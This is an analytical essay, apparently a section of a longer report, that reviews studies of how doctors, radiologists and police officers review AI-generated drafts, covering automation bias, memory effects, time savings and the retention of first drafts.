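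The evidence that editing made the drafts worse is also fragile. Each rater saw the same 50 drafts six times, once alongside each physician's notes, and may have begun to recognise them. When Song and colleagues counted only the first time a rater saw each case, the drafts no longer scored significantly higher than the edited notes on any measure. The edited notes' lead over the manual notes also shrank, and remained significant only for clinical usefulness. The raters agreed only weakly about correctness. A safer conclusion is that the drafts were good and the physicians added little beyond making them more concise.

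The manual session always came first, so the physicians had already read and written up every case before they saw a draft. Some of the time saved must therefore come from familiarity with the cases. The physicians were also exceptionally well prepared to review the drafts, because they had done more than source-first review normally requires. A physician seeing the case and the draft for the first time together might well have left the nonexistent splint in the summary.

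Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning each doctor to one way of working. Seventeen doctors in a Kyoto eye department completed the trial. Each produced a discharge summary and a referral letter for six simulated patients. Eight edited AI drafts, and nine wrote from the record using the same templates. This study comes closest of these to comparing draft-first review with writing, but the drafts had no planted errors and the doctors were not asked about the patients afterwards.

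The scores ranked in the opposite order from those in Seoul. On a scale from 0 to 10, edited summaries averaged 7.8, summaries doctors wrote themselves 6.9, and unedited drafts 6.0. For referral letters, the averages were 8.0, 6.8 and 5.3. Editing saved about a minute on summaries and added nearly a minute to referrals, but neither difference was statistically significant. In the main analysis, edited documents scored significantly higher than those doctors wrote themselves only for referrals.

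These doctors improved a mediocre draft until it was at least as good as what their colleagues wrote unaided, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a draft generally determines the reviewer's judgement. However, the trial was small, and only one expert rated each document. When a doctor had written a summary without AI, the raters correctly guessed this 76% of the time. Their scores covered style and layout as well as accuracy, so a higher score does not necessarily mean that the doctors caught the draft's errors.

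The quality of the drafts probably explains why the two experiments disagree. The Seoul team trained its model on 592 discharge cases from the hospital where they tested it, whereas the Kyoto system used a small general-purpose model to fill in a template. Draft quality varies in other hospitals too. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, a Dutch comparison of 292 pairs of summaries, found the AI's versions less complete than the doctors' but about equally correct. When the draft is already better than the doctor's own note, as in Seoul, a high rating for the final text is little indication of how carefully the doctor read the draft.

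### Real patients at Stanford

In the ten-week Stanford pilot by Grolleau and colleagues, the patients' own doctors received the drafts. According to Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026), the 11 doctors received a new draft for each patient every morning and were free to ignore it. They used AI text in 57% of the 384 discharges. The pilot had no control group, so its results can only be compared with the months before.

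The doctors gave feedback on 100 unedited drafts, reporting omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two. They rated one draft as likely to cause moderate harm. It stated that the patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but left out that he had finished treatment and was taking the tablets to prevent something else. Independent reviewers later decided that the omission posed no risk.

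These figures include only the errors that doctors noticed. In the passage that TechTarget quotes, Grolleau and colleagues write that the omissions "were identifiable during physician review", but doctors could not have reported omissions they failed to identify. The sample was also uneven, since doctors had chosen to use 88 of the 100 drafts. Some of the omissions concerned doubts about the diagnosis, or competing diagnoses that the draft did not fully convey. A doctor who was there when the team debated the diagnosis will notice that the draft leaves out that discussion, but one who arrived afterwards may never know there was any doubt.

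The doctors thought each draft saved them more than 10 minutes, but the record system's logs showed a saving of about three minutes at most, which was not statistically significant. The researchers attribute this gap to revising a draft feeling like less effort than writing one, and they describe the main benefit as "cognitive offloading". Average burnout scores fell, although three of the ten doctors who answered the survey reported a higher mental load.

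A doctor may lose no understanding if the draft spares her only clerical work, but if it spares her from working out how the nine days fit together, she may lack the understanding she needs when the daughter phones. The pilot did not separate these kinds of work. It does cast some doubt on the hope that doctors will use the time they save to study the difficult parts of the record, because they saved so little.

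The pilot also produced the best example of a doctor learning something from a draft. April Liang, a hospital doctor and one of the study's authors, found the drafts most helpful for complicated patients with long stays whom she had met shortly before discharge. One draft drew her attention to a patient's anaemia, which was not central to the admission but was something the primary care team needed to know about. She told Stanford University that the draft had highlighted things "that I wasn't fully aware of".

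This is one doctor's account, and she helped run the study. But her situation is very similar to that of the doctor who took over the ward two days ago. Without a draft, that doctor may work from a colleague's handover note rather than the whole record.

### How much doctors change in ordinary use

Many more doctors use AI to draft notes of clinic visits. An ambient scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient and turns it into a note, which the doctor edits and approves. Because she has just taken part in the conversation, she knows the source before she sees the draft. This should make errors easier to catch than in a discharge summary about days when she was not on the ward.

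Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, followed 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, who used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes over two months in 2024. Editing data were available for 960 of the notes. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unchanged. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for the lightest editor to 69.3% for the heaviest.

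The physicians also rated 356 drafts, usually within a few hours of the visit. They found omissions in 18% and hallucinations in 11.5%, and judged that 19 drafts (5.3%) had an error that could do serious harm if uncorrected. One contained an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which was not the plan, and another contained a false statement that the patient had diabetes. If the rated drafts were typical, about 400 of the pilot's notes started out with an error this serious.

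Together, the editing figures and the physicians' ratings do not show that physicians were signing dangerous notes unread. Two-thirds of the rated drafts had no faults that the physician could see, so leaving one note in seven untouched may have been reasonable. The average edit of 1.9% is about six words in a 300-word note, which is enough to delete a false diagnosis. Taylor and colleagues are still investigating how the editing figures relate to the ratings, so for now a low editing rate could mean a good draft, a careless reader or both.

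The kinds of changes doctors make are more reassuring than the amount they change. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared drafts with final notes for 200 visits at the University of California, Irvine, and classified 713 edited passages, some in several categories. Forty per cent involved tests, procedures or orders for them, 30% symptoms, 27% medication and 26% diagnoses. Only about 7% involved tone or how certain the note sounded. Clinicians who added a missing dose or narrowed a vague diagnosis were clearly reading for content. But Guo and colleagues sampled only notes that clinicians had edited, and did not look for errors left in them.

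Family doctors in another study, *Ambient scribe in general practice*, reported adjusting nearly every summary. One kept making his own notes because he could not rely on the system. This was in effect source-first review, and it took up some of the time the scribe was supposed to save.

### What the doctors remember

A few users of an AI scribe found that rereading its summaries, unlike rereading their own notes, did not prompt them to recall the consultation and diagnosis. They were part of a pilot in the English Midlands, which Cresswell, Rose and colleagues (2026) evaluated in *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* by interviewing 45 people and observing consultations for 16 hours. One family doctor complained that reading what had happened last time took five minutes, when his own brief notes would have taken 20 seconds.

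For *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 family doctors in Toronto who had used scribes, and five said their recall was worse. The doctors also struggled to remember what a patient had said when they needed to correct the draft. This would weaken the advantage of having been at the visit, particularly for doctors who leave their notes until the end of the day.

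This may be because writing a note is part of how doctors think about a patient. A hospital doctor in the English evaluation described dictating a letter as remembering the case and distilling it into a narrative. In *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting*, a clinician said that having to think through a note "changes and solidifies your understanding", and that writing sometimes led to a new idea about the patient. If that is common, a doctor who only edits loses a chance to notice what she missed while seeing the patient, as well as the memory benefit of the generation effect.

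Other clinicians report the opposite. In *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden*, they used the AI's notes to recall visits in more detail than they would have recorded themselves. Both accounts can be true. A doctor's own three lines record what struck her as important, and they may remind her of much that she never wrote down. An AI note includes more of what people said, so it is better for looking up a forgotten detail, but it may be worse at reminding her what she thought. It can also omit the reasoning altogether. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, a study of clinicians' online discussions, describes a complaint about an AI discharge summary that listed an unusual combination of painkillers without explaining why it was chosen.

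The interviews cannot show how common poorer recall is, or whether it is real. Five of the 17 doctors mentioned it, but nobody tested their recall, and most of the 17 had used a scribe for less than six months. Scribes might even improve memory of the visit itself, because ten of the 17 said they listened more actively when they did not have to type, and people usually remember more of what they attend to. Any such benefit would not extend to a discharge summary when the doctor was not there for the week it describes.

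*Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing what doctors know about a patient. Eight physicians answered 19 questions about the medical history of each of eight patients with heart failure. For some patients they had only the record, and for others they also had an AI summary with references to the original notes. They answered 88.1% of the questions correctly with the record alone and 86.7% with both. They took around ten minutes per patient in both conditions, and neither the difference in accuracy nor the difference in time was significant.

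When the physicians had a summary, they relied on it alone for 69.5% of the questions, with no apparent loss of accuracy. That share was 83% for questions about cardiac procedures but only 28% for questions about reasons to avoid a common class of heart drugs, for which they mostly went back to the record. An optimist would hope that reviewers behave this way, using the draft for what it covers well and the source for the rest.

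However, the questions themselves prompted the physicians to check the record. A physician who has to answer whether a patient can take a drug will notice if the summary omits the answer, but a doctor signing a draft has no list of 19 things to look for. Verma and colleagues also designed the summaries around the facts that matter in heart failure, so the share of tested facts they included (*k*) was probably high. And because the physicians had all the material in front of them as they answered, their scores show that they could find a fact about the patient in a few minutes, not that they could answer a call about the patient without looking it up.

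## Radiologists shown AI findings and draft reports

A radiologist usually has the image on the screen next to the AI's findings while she reports on it, whereas a doctor can sign a discharge summary without opening the patient's record. Yet in experiments, radiologists shown AI findings overlook cancers that they had found in the same images without AI. This suggests that failing to open the source is not the only reason reviewers miss errors.

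### Cancers the AI did not mark

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme interpret 60 mammograms (breast X-rays) while cameras tracked their eyes. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. Six weeks later they read the same cases with Lunit, a commercial AI system that outlines suspicious regions and scores each from 0 to 100. The screen showed outlines only for regions that scored 10 or more. The researchers deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong. It missed the cancer in 14 cases and flagged something harmless in 14 others. It was right about the remaining 32, of which 26 were cancers.

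Sensitivity is the share of cancers that a reader detects. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it, so a typical reader found ten of the 14 alone and five or six with AI. Sensitivity fell by 32 percentage points, as AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* correctly reports, or by 45% in relative terms. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) instead says that sensitivity was "32 percent higher" without AI, which would make it only about 51%.

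The cameras recorded fixations, the pauses the eye makes on one spot. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.47 fixations per second without AI and 0.44 with it. The difference was statistically significant, but over 25 seconds, the median reading time for cases with no outlines, it comes to less than one fixation. That fixation might have landed on the tumour, but the rates cover whole cases and don't show where readers looked less. Many readers may have looked straight at a tumour, seen no outline around it and dismissed it.

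Taib and colleagues also found that individual fixations became slightly shorter, from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds, in the cases where the AI raised a false alarm. AuntMinnie instead links this change to the missed cancers. With AI, the readers' median specificity in the false-alarm cases, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, rose from 21% to 39%.

Automation bias would have had the opposite effect, since readers who followed the AI's false alarms would have cleared fewer healthy women. The AI's scores may explain the result. AuntMinnie shows one normal mammogram on which the AI drew three outlines, two scoring 35 out of 100 and one scoring 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without AI, but only two did with AI. In the study, any outline on a healthy breast counted as a false alarm, but a reader already worried about a shadow might find a score of 10 reassuring.

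In both kinds of case, the readers became less willing to call a woman back for tests. That could explain part of the lost sensitivity even if their attention didn't lapse. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, observed the same shift in a larger Swedish set in which half the women had cancer. Sensitivity fell from 81% to 75% with AI, and specificity rose from 67% to 86%. When radiologists originally screened the same women in ordinary practice, sensitivity was 61% and specificity was 98%. Radiologists in an experiment full of cancers apparently call back far more women than they normally would, and an AI system set up for ordinary screening seems to bring their recall rate closer to normal.

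Two-thirds of the mammograms in Taib's set showed cancer, so the 71% is probably higher than those readers would manage in a clinic. The AI round also always came second, and no group read the cases twice without AI. The direction of the result is credible, because 32 points is a large change and experienced readers had already shown they could find these tumours, but the size of the change is much less certain.

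### Where the eyes go

Other eye-tracking experiments found that AI can improve how radiologists search an image. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers and colleagues had 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. With AI, the radiologists spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and their overall accuracy improved. Reading times were similar, at 29.4 seconds without AI and 30.8 seconds with it (Diagnostic Imaging, 2025).

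Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, which is true if the cancer lies in an area that attracts attention. A radiologist who spends less time on the rest of the breast is less likely to find a tumour there that the AI has missed. This may not happen with every kind of display. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study with chest X-rays, found that boxes around suspected lesions led radiologists to take longer and cover more of the lungs.

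An explicit wrong answer may also make people look harder than a missing outline does. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) asked 56 medical students and doctors whether chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. The AI's advice was wrong in six of 24 cases, and participants looked back and forth between the advice and the image more often in those cases. Half of them could also open a card with instructions on which part of the image to check and what to look for. When the advice was wrong, this group switched between the advice and the image an average of 8.5 times per case, compared with 6.0 in the group without the card, and spent 5.1 seconds on the image instead of 4.3.

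Looking more led to few extra corrections. Participants rejected the wrong advice 56.5% of the time with the card and 51.2% without it. The second figure is about what guessing would achieve on a yes-or-no question. The images with wrong advice may have been harder than the others. This can't be ruled out, because each image came with the same advice for everyone and nobody read the images without AI. Still, these participants had the source in front of them and consulted it repeatedly, but they accepted nearly half of the false statements about it.

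### Advice before or after a first reading

In a 2026 experiment, *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues compared source-first with draft-first review, using AI ratings instead of drafts. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart: first without AI, then with AI ratings, and finally with AI ratings and heatmaps. The ratings resembled the categories of BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Without telling the radiologists, the researchers shifted 30% of the ratings by one category, making them wrong but plausible.

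In half of the readings with shifted ratings, the radiologist saw the AI's rating before deciding, and the researchers counted how often she followed it. In the other half, she read the mammogram first, and they counted how often she changed a correct judgement to match the AI's wrong one. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports the results, and the middle group's rates can be calculated from them by subtraction.

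| Readers | Followed a wrong rating shown first | Changed a correct judgement after seeing a wrong rating |
|---|---|---|
| Low experience | 41.7% | 38.3% |
| Medium experience | 36.7% | 35.0% |
| High experience | 30.0% | 28.3% |
| All six | 36.1% | 33.9% |
| All six, with heatmaps | 17.8% | 17.2% |

Reading the mammogram first made almost no difference. The overall gap is four readings out of 180, which could easily be chance, though a sample this small could also miss a real difference of about ten percentage points.

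The two columns also measure slightly different things. Radiologists often disagree by one category, so some of those who "followed" a wrong rating would have chosen it anyway, which inflates the first column. The second column counts only changes of mind, and its denominator of 180 apparently includes first readings that were already wrong and so could not change from right to wrong. Correcting for both would bring the rates closer together and might reverse their order.

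The result raises doubts about source-first review and about a simple account of anchoring. If anchoring worked that simply, radiologists who had just rated a mammogram would stay close to their own rating, but about a third of the time they switched to the AI's. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* suggests why. When radiology residents changed a rating after seeing an AI's output, they gave two main reasons about equally often: the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, or they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI.

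Pesapane nevertheless recommends that radiologists read the images before seeing the AI's output. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, he calls this the "cheapest available protection" against anchoring on someone else's answer, but his own experiment gives that claim little support. A better argument is that if the radiologist writes down her first judgement, as he also advises, her department can later see where she changed it and whether she was right to.

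Heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the AI's output, cut both error rates roughly in half. The least experienced radiologists gained most. When they saw the AI's rating first, the share of wrong ratings they followed fell from 41.7% to 20%. But these results may overstate how useful heatmaps are. The researchers created the errors by altering the AI's rating, and if they left the heatmap unchanged, a radiologist could notice that the two didn't match. When a real AI system makes a mistake, its heatmap comes from the same faulty analysis and may match the wrong rating. The heatmap session also came last, when the radiologists had seen every case twice and had more experience of the AI being wrong.

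More experienced radiologists made fewer errors in this experiment, but with two radiologists per group the differences are only suggestive. A larger experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, found the same pattern among 27 radiologists. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the supposed AI suggested the right category and 45.5% when it suggested the wrong one. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly. The first ten suggestions were always correct, to establish the system's credibility, which may be why its later errors reduced accuracy so much.

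### Wrong answers with good reasons

A draft can persuade a radiologist more easily than an outline or a category because it can contain an argument. In 2026, researchers at Seoul National University Hospital studied the effect of such arguments, as reported in AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*. Ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases, then saw a language model's suggested diagnosis and its reasons. The system was right in 76% of cases when it used GPT-5 and in 27% when it used the older GPT-4o.

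Better rationales made readers less likely to reject a correct suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) and more likely to accept an incorrect one (odds ratio 1.71). If readers would otherwise accept 30% of incorrect suggestions, better rationales would raise that to about 42%. Greater expertise made readers less likely to accept an incorrect suggestion (odds ratio 0.54), which would lower the 30% to about 19%.

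In one case, a 50-year-old woman had a lump on her chest wall, and the correct diagnosis was a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura. The model suggested synovial sarcoma, a cancer, and described a well-defined nodule spanning the pleura and the space between two ribs in support. The rationale scored four out of five for quality, and four of the five readers accepted the wrong diagnosis. A radiologist who checked such a description against the scan could find it accurate and still be misled, because the same features can suggest more than one disease.

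The study comes close to testing whether fluent prose worsens automation bias, though a good rationale is more than fluent writing. GPT-5, the more accurate system, received only descriptions written by radiologists who had already examined the images, while GPT-4o received the images. The difference in accuracy, 76% versus 27%, therefore reflects the expert descriptions as well as the newer model.

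### Editing a draft report

An early experiment with whole draft reports was more encouraging. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) had one radiologist and two residents report on 20 chest CT scans. Each reader edited a draft for half of the scans and a standard template for the other half. GPT-4 produced the drafts from the original radiologists' reports, and the researchers had it insert one to three errors, including false findings and omissions, in half the cases.

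Median reporting time fell from 573 seconds with the template to 435 with a draft. The final reports averaged 0.27 clinically significant errors when readers started from a draft (about eight errors in 30 reports) and 0.38 when they started from the template (about 11 in 29), but the difference was not statistically significant. About 15 of the 30 drafts had at least one planted error, so the readers must have removed many of these errors, unless most were too minor to count as clinically significant. The paper doesn't report the share they caught (*c*), and three readers are too few to estimate it well.

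The comparison also favored the drafts more than it appears to. The template was itself prewritten text that described every organ as normal until the reader changed it. A reader who overlooked a nodule would leave a false "no mass" in the report under either method. The experiment therefore compared a draft containing some of the findings with one containing none, rather than with a blank page. The software also highlighted every abnormal finding in the AI's draft, whether or not it was correct, which drew readers' attention to invented findings but not to omitted ones. Four of the seven authors worked part-time for a radiology AI company.

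A 2025 study examined routine use across an academic health system, where radiologists used a generative model to draft reports on plain X-rays from November 2023 to April 2024. Researchers compared 11,980 X-rays reported with the model and the same number reported without it. Reports took an average of 159.8 seconds with the model and 189.2 seconds without it, a 15.5% reduction. Other radiologists reviewed 800 of the X-ray studies and found no significant difference in clinical accuracy or text quality.

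This is better evidence than the pilot about ordinary practice, where radiologists read real drafts for real patients. But the researchers did not randomly assign X-rays to the two methods, and they matched them only by whether they showed the chest. The review is also too small to rule out a modest rise in serious errors. If 1% of ordinary reports contained a serious error, drafts doubled that rate, and the 800 studies were evenly split, we would expect four serious errors without drafts and eight with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The reviewers presumably also had the finished report beside the image, so they could have missed the same omissions as radiologists editing a draft.

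### How routine use can look safe

Planted-error experiments and studies of routine use can both be right, because they measure different things. Taib's experiment measured what happens when the AI has missed a cancer, whereas a department that compares all its reports measures the average result across cases, most of which the AI gets right.

Overall sensitivity can stay the same even when radiologists using AI overlook more of the cancers that the AI misses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clinic screens 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer, and the AI misses six of the cancers. At the rates in Taib's experiment, radiologists would find about four of those six without AI and about two with it. If the AI also helps them find two more of the other 54, the clinic detects as many cancers as before, but it misses two that a radiologist working alone would probably have found.

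*AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* found that AI raised readers' overall accuracy from 68.9% to 90.0%, on a measure where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. But when the AI missed an abnormality, the same readers went along with the error 70% of the time, which the overall accuracy figure doesn't show.

Real drafts also contain far fewer serious faults than researchers plant in experiments, though they are not close to perfect. A 2026 systematic review, *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, describes a large evaluation of chest X-ray reports in which raters found missed findings in 18.5% of assessments of AI reports and 17.8% of assessments of radiologists' reports. They found false findings in 11.3% and 9.7%, respectively. In the earlier formula, *D* was close to *W*, so a study comparing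 the final reports would find little wrong even if radiologists signed the drafts without reading them.

Even the experiments that count how often people follow bad advice use different denominators. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026) reports an automation bias rate of 7% among 28 pathology experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI. This rate counts correct judgements that wrong advice overturned. It depends partly on how often the AI errs, so it can be low because the AI is usually right. Pesapane's 34% is a share of only those cases in which the researchers had made the advice wrong. In Aubreville's experiment, time pressure did not make reversals of correct judgements more frequent, but it appeared to make them more severe.

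Breast screening offers a way to measure *c* in routine use, because a biopsy or the next screening round often reveals cancers that the AI missed. A clinic that keeps the AI's original output can go back to those cases and count how many the radiologist caught at the time. It would also need a comparison group of mammograms that radiologists read without AI, and because such cancers are rare, it would have to collect cases over years or across many hospitals.

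## Police reports drafted from body-camera recordings

A police officer checks a drafted arrest report partly against his own memory, which reading the draft may already have changed. A radiologist who doubts a draft can还 look again at the same unchanged scan. The officer's memory is also evidence, because months later he may have to testify about what he saw, and lawyers will compare his testimony with the report. If the same AI error is in both, they will seem to corroborate each other.

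### From the recording to the signature

The most popular product for drafting these reports is Draft One, from Axon, a large maker of body cameras and stun guns. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the process. When an officer stops recording, the camera's audio uploads automatically and software transcribes it. Five minutes later he can ask for a draft. He selects the recordings, enters the type of incident, the seriousness of the charge and whether he made an arrest, and chooses a length of about 200 to 800 words. The software then suggests details that the transcript may lack, which he can type, dictate or skip. A language model writes the narrative from the transcript, the officer's additions and instructions from Axon that the officer doesn't see.

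If the officer accepts the draft, he can't submit it until he has dealt with every bracketed gap, which marks where the audio lacked necessary information. Departments can also have the software plant obvious errors that he must remove before submitting the report, or require a minimum amount of editing. Finally, he types his name under a statement that he has reviewed the report and is willing to testify to its accuracy. In the standard wording, he states that he believes the report to be "an accurate representation of my recollection of the reported events".

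These checks make it harder to submit a draft unread, but they don't make anyone compare it with the recording. An officer can spot an absurd planted sentence by skimming, but to spot a plausible false one he has to remember the incident well or play the footage, which the software displays beside the text. A minimum editing requirement has the same weakness as edit distance, because he can meet it by rewording sentences that were already correct.

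Draft One works from speech, not video, so Axon advises officers to describe what they see out loud. If nobody mentions that a man was sweating and kept looking at the door, the draft can't include it. In Just Science's *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), a podcast for people who work in criminal justice, former deputy police chief Christian Quinn argues that such signs often matter more than the words, especially when someone is lying.

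The drafts can also contain made-up details. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, found that one draft wrongly placed an officer at a scene, according to Criminal Legal News' *Generative Suspicion*. They stopped accepting police narratives produced with AI.

A draft can also be right about something the officer has forgotten. Fortune (2024) describes Gilbert, a police sergeant in Oklahoma City who usually spent 30 to 45 minutes writing up a search. Draft One produced a report in eight seconds, and he called it completely accurate. It included the colour of the suspects' car, which another officer had mentioned but Gilbert did not remember hearing. The detail improved the report, but an officer who signs the standard statement vouches for such a detail as part of his recollection. By the time of a trial, he may be unable to tell whether he heard it at the scene or read it in the draft.

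### What a false report does to memory

Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, tested whether errors in an AI police report change what people remember. The 432 participants read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, 24 hours later, an AI-generated report of it that was either accurate or contained false details. They then took memory tests and rated their perceptions of the incident. The false details significantly impaired memory and influenced perceptions, so the misinformation effect also occurs with AI police reports.

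The researchers also tested two safeguards: actively looking for errors in the report and watching the body-camera footage. Both reduced the harm. The journal abstract calls them "largely effective", but the researchers' conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?*, describes the protection as partial. Neither abstract gives effect sizes, so readers can't tell from them how much harm remained or which safeguard worked better.

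The false details had more influence on participants who strongly identified with the police. This doesn't show that officers would be especially vulnerable, because the participants were apparently not officers, and those who identified with the police may have been more inclined to trust a police report. An officer reading an AI draft about an incident he handled doesn't have that reason to defer to it.

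Other differences also suggest that the effect could be smaller in officers. The participants knew the incident only from a text they had read the day before, whereas an officer was there and often reads the draft within hours. The participants also only read the report, without editing or signing it. On the other hand, an officer may reread his report several times before a trial, and he could pick up the error each time.

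The result for error-hunting is encouraging because reviewers are already supposed to do something close to it. But the participants did it only once, and because they were told to. An officer who has found nothing wrong in his last fifty drafts will probably check the next one less carefully.

Footage may also fail to fully protect people from a false report. Discover's *Even With Police Body Cam Footage, Witnesses Can Be Misled* describes an earlier experiment in which a falsified police report misled volunteers even though the footage didn't support it. In that experiment too, people who identified more with the police relied more on the report.

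A small study of witnesses adds little to this. Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Tell Me What I Missed*, showed 28 people a 36-second video of a robbery and had them write a statement with GPT-4. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to ask some of them open questions, as a trained investigator would. An hour later, both groups got about 24 of 50 questions about the video right. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a difference of three questions. More importantly, everyone used AI, so the study can't show whether writing with a chatbot helped or harmed their memory.

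### No time saved, and no better reports

If drafts saved officers a lot of time, the officers could use some of it to check the footage. In *No Man's Hand*, Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) tested whether drafts save time. They randomly assigned 42 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, to use Axon's Draft One and 43 to write as usual, and timed 755 reports from opening to submission. They found no significant saving, although an officer whose department was trying the product had said in Axon's publicity that it cut report-writing time by 82%.

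The main estimate was a saving of 30 minutes per report, but it is too imprecise to be of much use. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 107 minutes saved to 48 minutes lost, evidently because a few reports stayed open for many hours. Adams and colleagues also analysed the logarithm of the time, which gives those reports less weight. By that measure, reports took about 2% less time with AI, and the interval runs from roughly 20% less to 20% more. This rules out a saving anywhere near 82%, but not a saving of a few minutes.

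The trial also timed the whole report. Much of a police report is data entry about each person and piece of property, which Draft One doesn't do. An officer who saved ten minutes on the narrative and used them to check the footage would have the same total time as one who saved no time on drafting, so the trial doesn't show how carefully officers reviewed their drafts.

In a survey after the trial, Boehme, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Writing at the speed of hype*, found that 48% of the officers who had used the tool thought it saved them time, a more favourable view than the measured times supported. The Stanford doctors overestimated their time savings in the same way. Supervisors in Manchester also thought the reports had become better and more complete.

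That second impression did not hold up when reviewers judged reports without knowing which ones involved AI. In Adams and colleagues' rating study, 92 reviewers of sergeant rank or above gave 354 ratings of 80 reports from a randomised trial. They had been responsible for approving reports for an average of 21.8 years. Officers had drafted 20 of the reports with Draft One, according to a post by the ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation. The reviewers did no better than chance at identifying these. They saw no difference in overall quality, but rated the AI reports lower on accuracy (p = 0.038). The estimated difference in accuracy would move an average report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th.

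The evidence on accuracy is weaker than the p-value of 0.038 suggests, because the researchers compared six qualities and the result would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for six comparisons. All six estimates were worse for the AI reports, and the researchers calculate that this would happen by chance about 3% of the time. But that calculation treats the six ratings as independent, and a reviewer who dislikes a report will probably mark it down on several of them. The accuracy ratings also measure how accurate a report seemed to an experienced reader, not how many errors it contained when checked against the recording.

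The reviewers' decisions are more informative. They approved about 22% of the reports in each group. The ACLU post takes the accuracy ratings as a sign that experienced managers aren't misled by polished AI prose. Adams and colleagues are less reassured, because the reviewers tended to rate the AI reports as less complete, as one would expect of drafts made from a transcript, yet approved them just as often. Their reading seems better, since a low rating protects nobody if the report is approved anyway. Still, the reviewers sent back almost four in five reports, so they were hardly rubber-stamping them. A supervisor who wasn't at the scene has no way of knowing about details missing from the report, such as a man who kept looking at the door.

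### Why the first draft matters

None of these studies measured the share of a draft's errors that officers catch (*c*). For a long time, police departments could not have measured it either. In a July 2025 investigation, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, found that Draft One did not keep its first drafts. Officers typically copied the edited text into their department's own record system, and the original disappeared when they closed the window. The log recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but not what the officer had changed. An Axon product manager had told police this was deliberate, because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches".

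Suppose a report says that a man made a threatening gesture, but the footage shows that he did not. The AI may have inferred the gesture from what people were shouting and the officer missed the error, or the officer may have added it himself. Anyone with the AI's first draft could quickly check whether the gesture was in it. Without that draft, an officer who added the gesture can blame the software, and an honest officer has no way to prove that the software was at fault.

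The same gap keeps researchers from measuring how well officers review drafts. Comparing the final report with the footage reveals only the faults that remain, which number *D*(1 − *c*) plus any the officer added. If two faults remain, the officer may have reviewed the draft carefully and caught eight of its ten faults, or he may have caught neither of its two, perhaps without reading it at all.

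Running the audio through the software again would not recover the original draft. A language model can produce different text each time, and according to Axon's guide, the system doesn't store the details an officer typed or dictated.

Axon could learn more than its customers about how officers edit drafts. Axon's *FAQ* (2025) describes a programme in which a language model compares drafts with the submitted reports and summarises the edits, leaving out personal information. Axon could use these summaries to learn which kinds of mistake officers often correct, but not which mistakes they miss. The summaries also would not help a defendant find out who wrote a particular sentence.

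Two American states have passed laws on AI-drafted police reports. Utah's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) took effect in May 2025, and California's *Penal Code section 13663* took effect in January 2026.

| Requirement | California | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The report states that AI wrote some or all of it, and names the program | The report states that it contains AI-generated content |
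| Signature | The officer verifies that he reviewed the report and that its facts are true | The author certifies that he read and reviewed it for accuracy |
| First AI draft | The agency keeps it as long as the final report | No requirement |
| Audit trail | Shows who used AI, and which recordings | No requirement |

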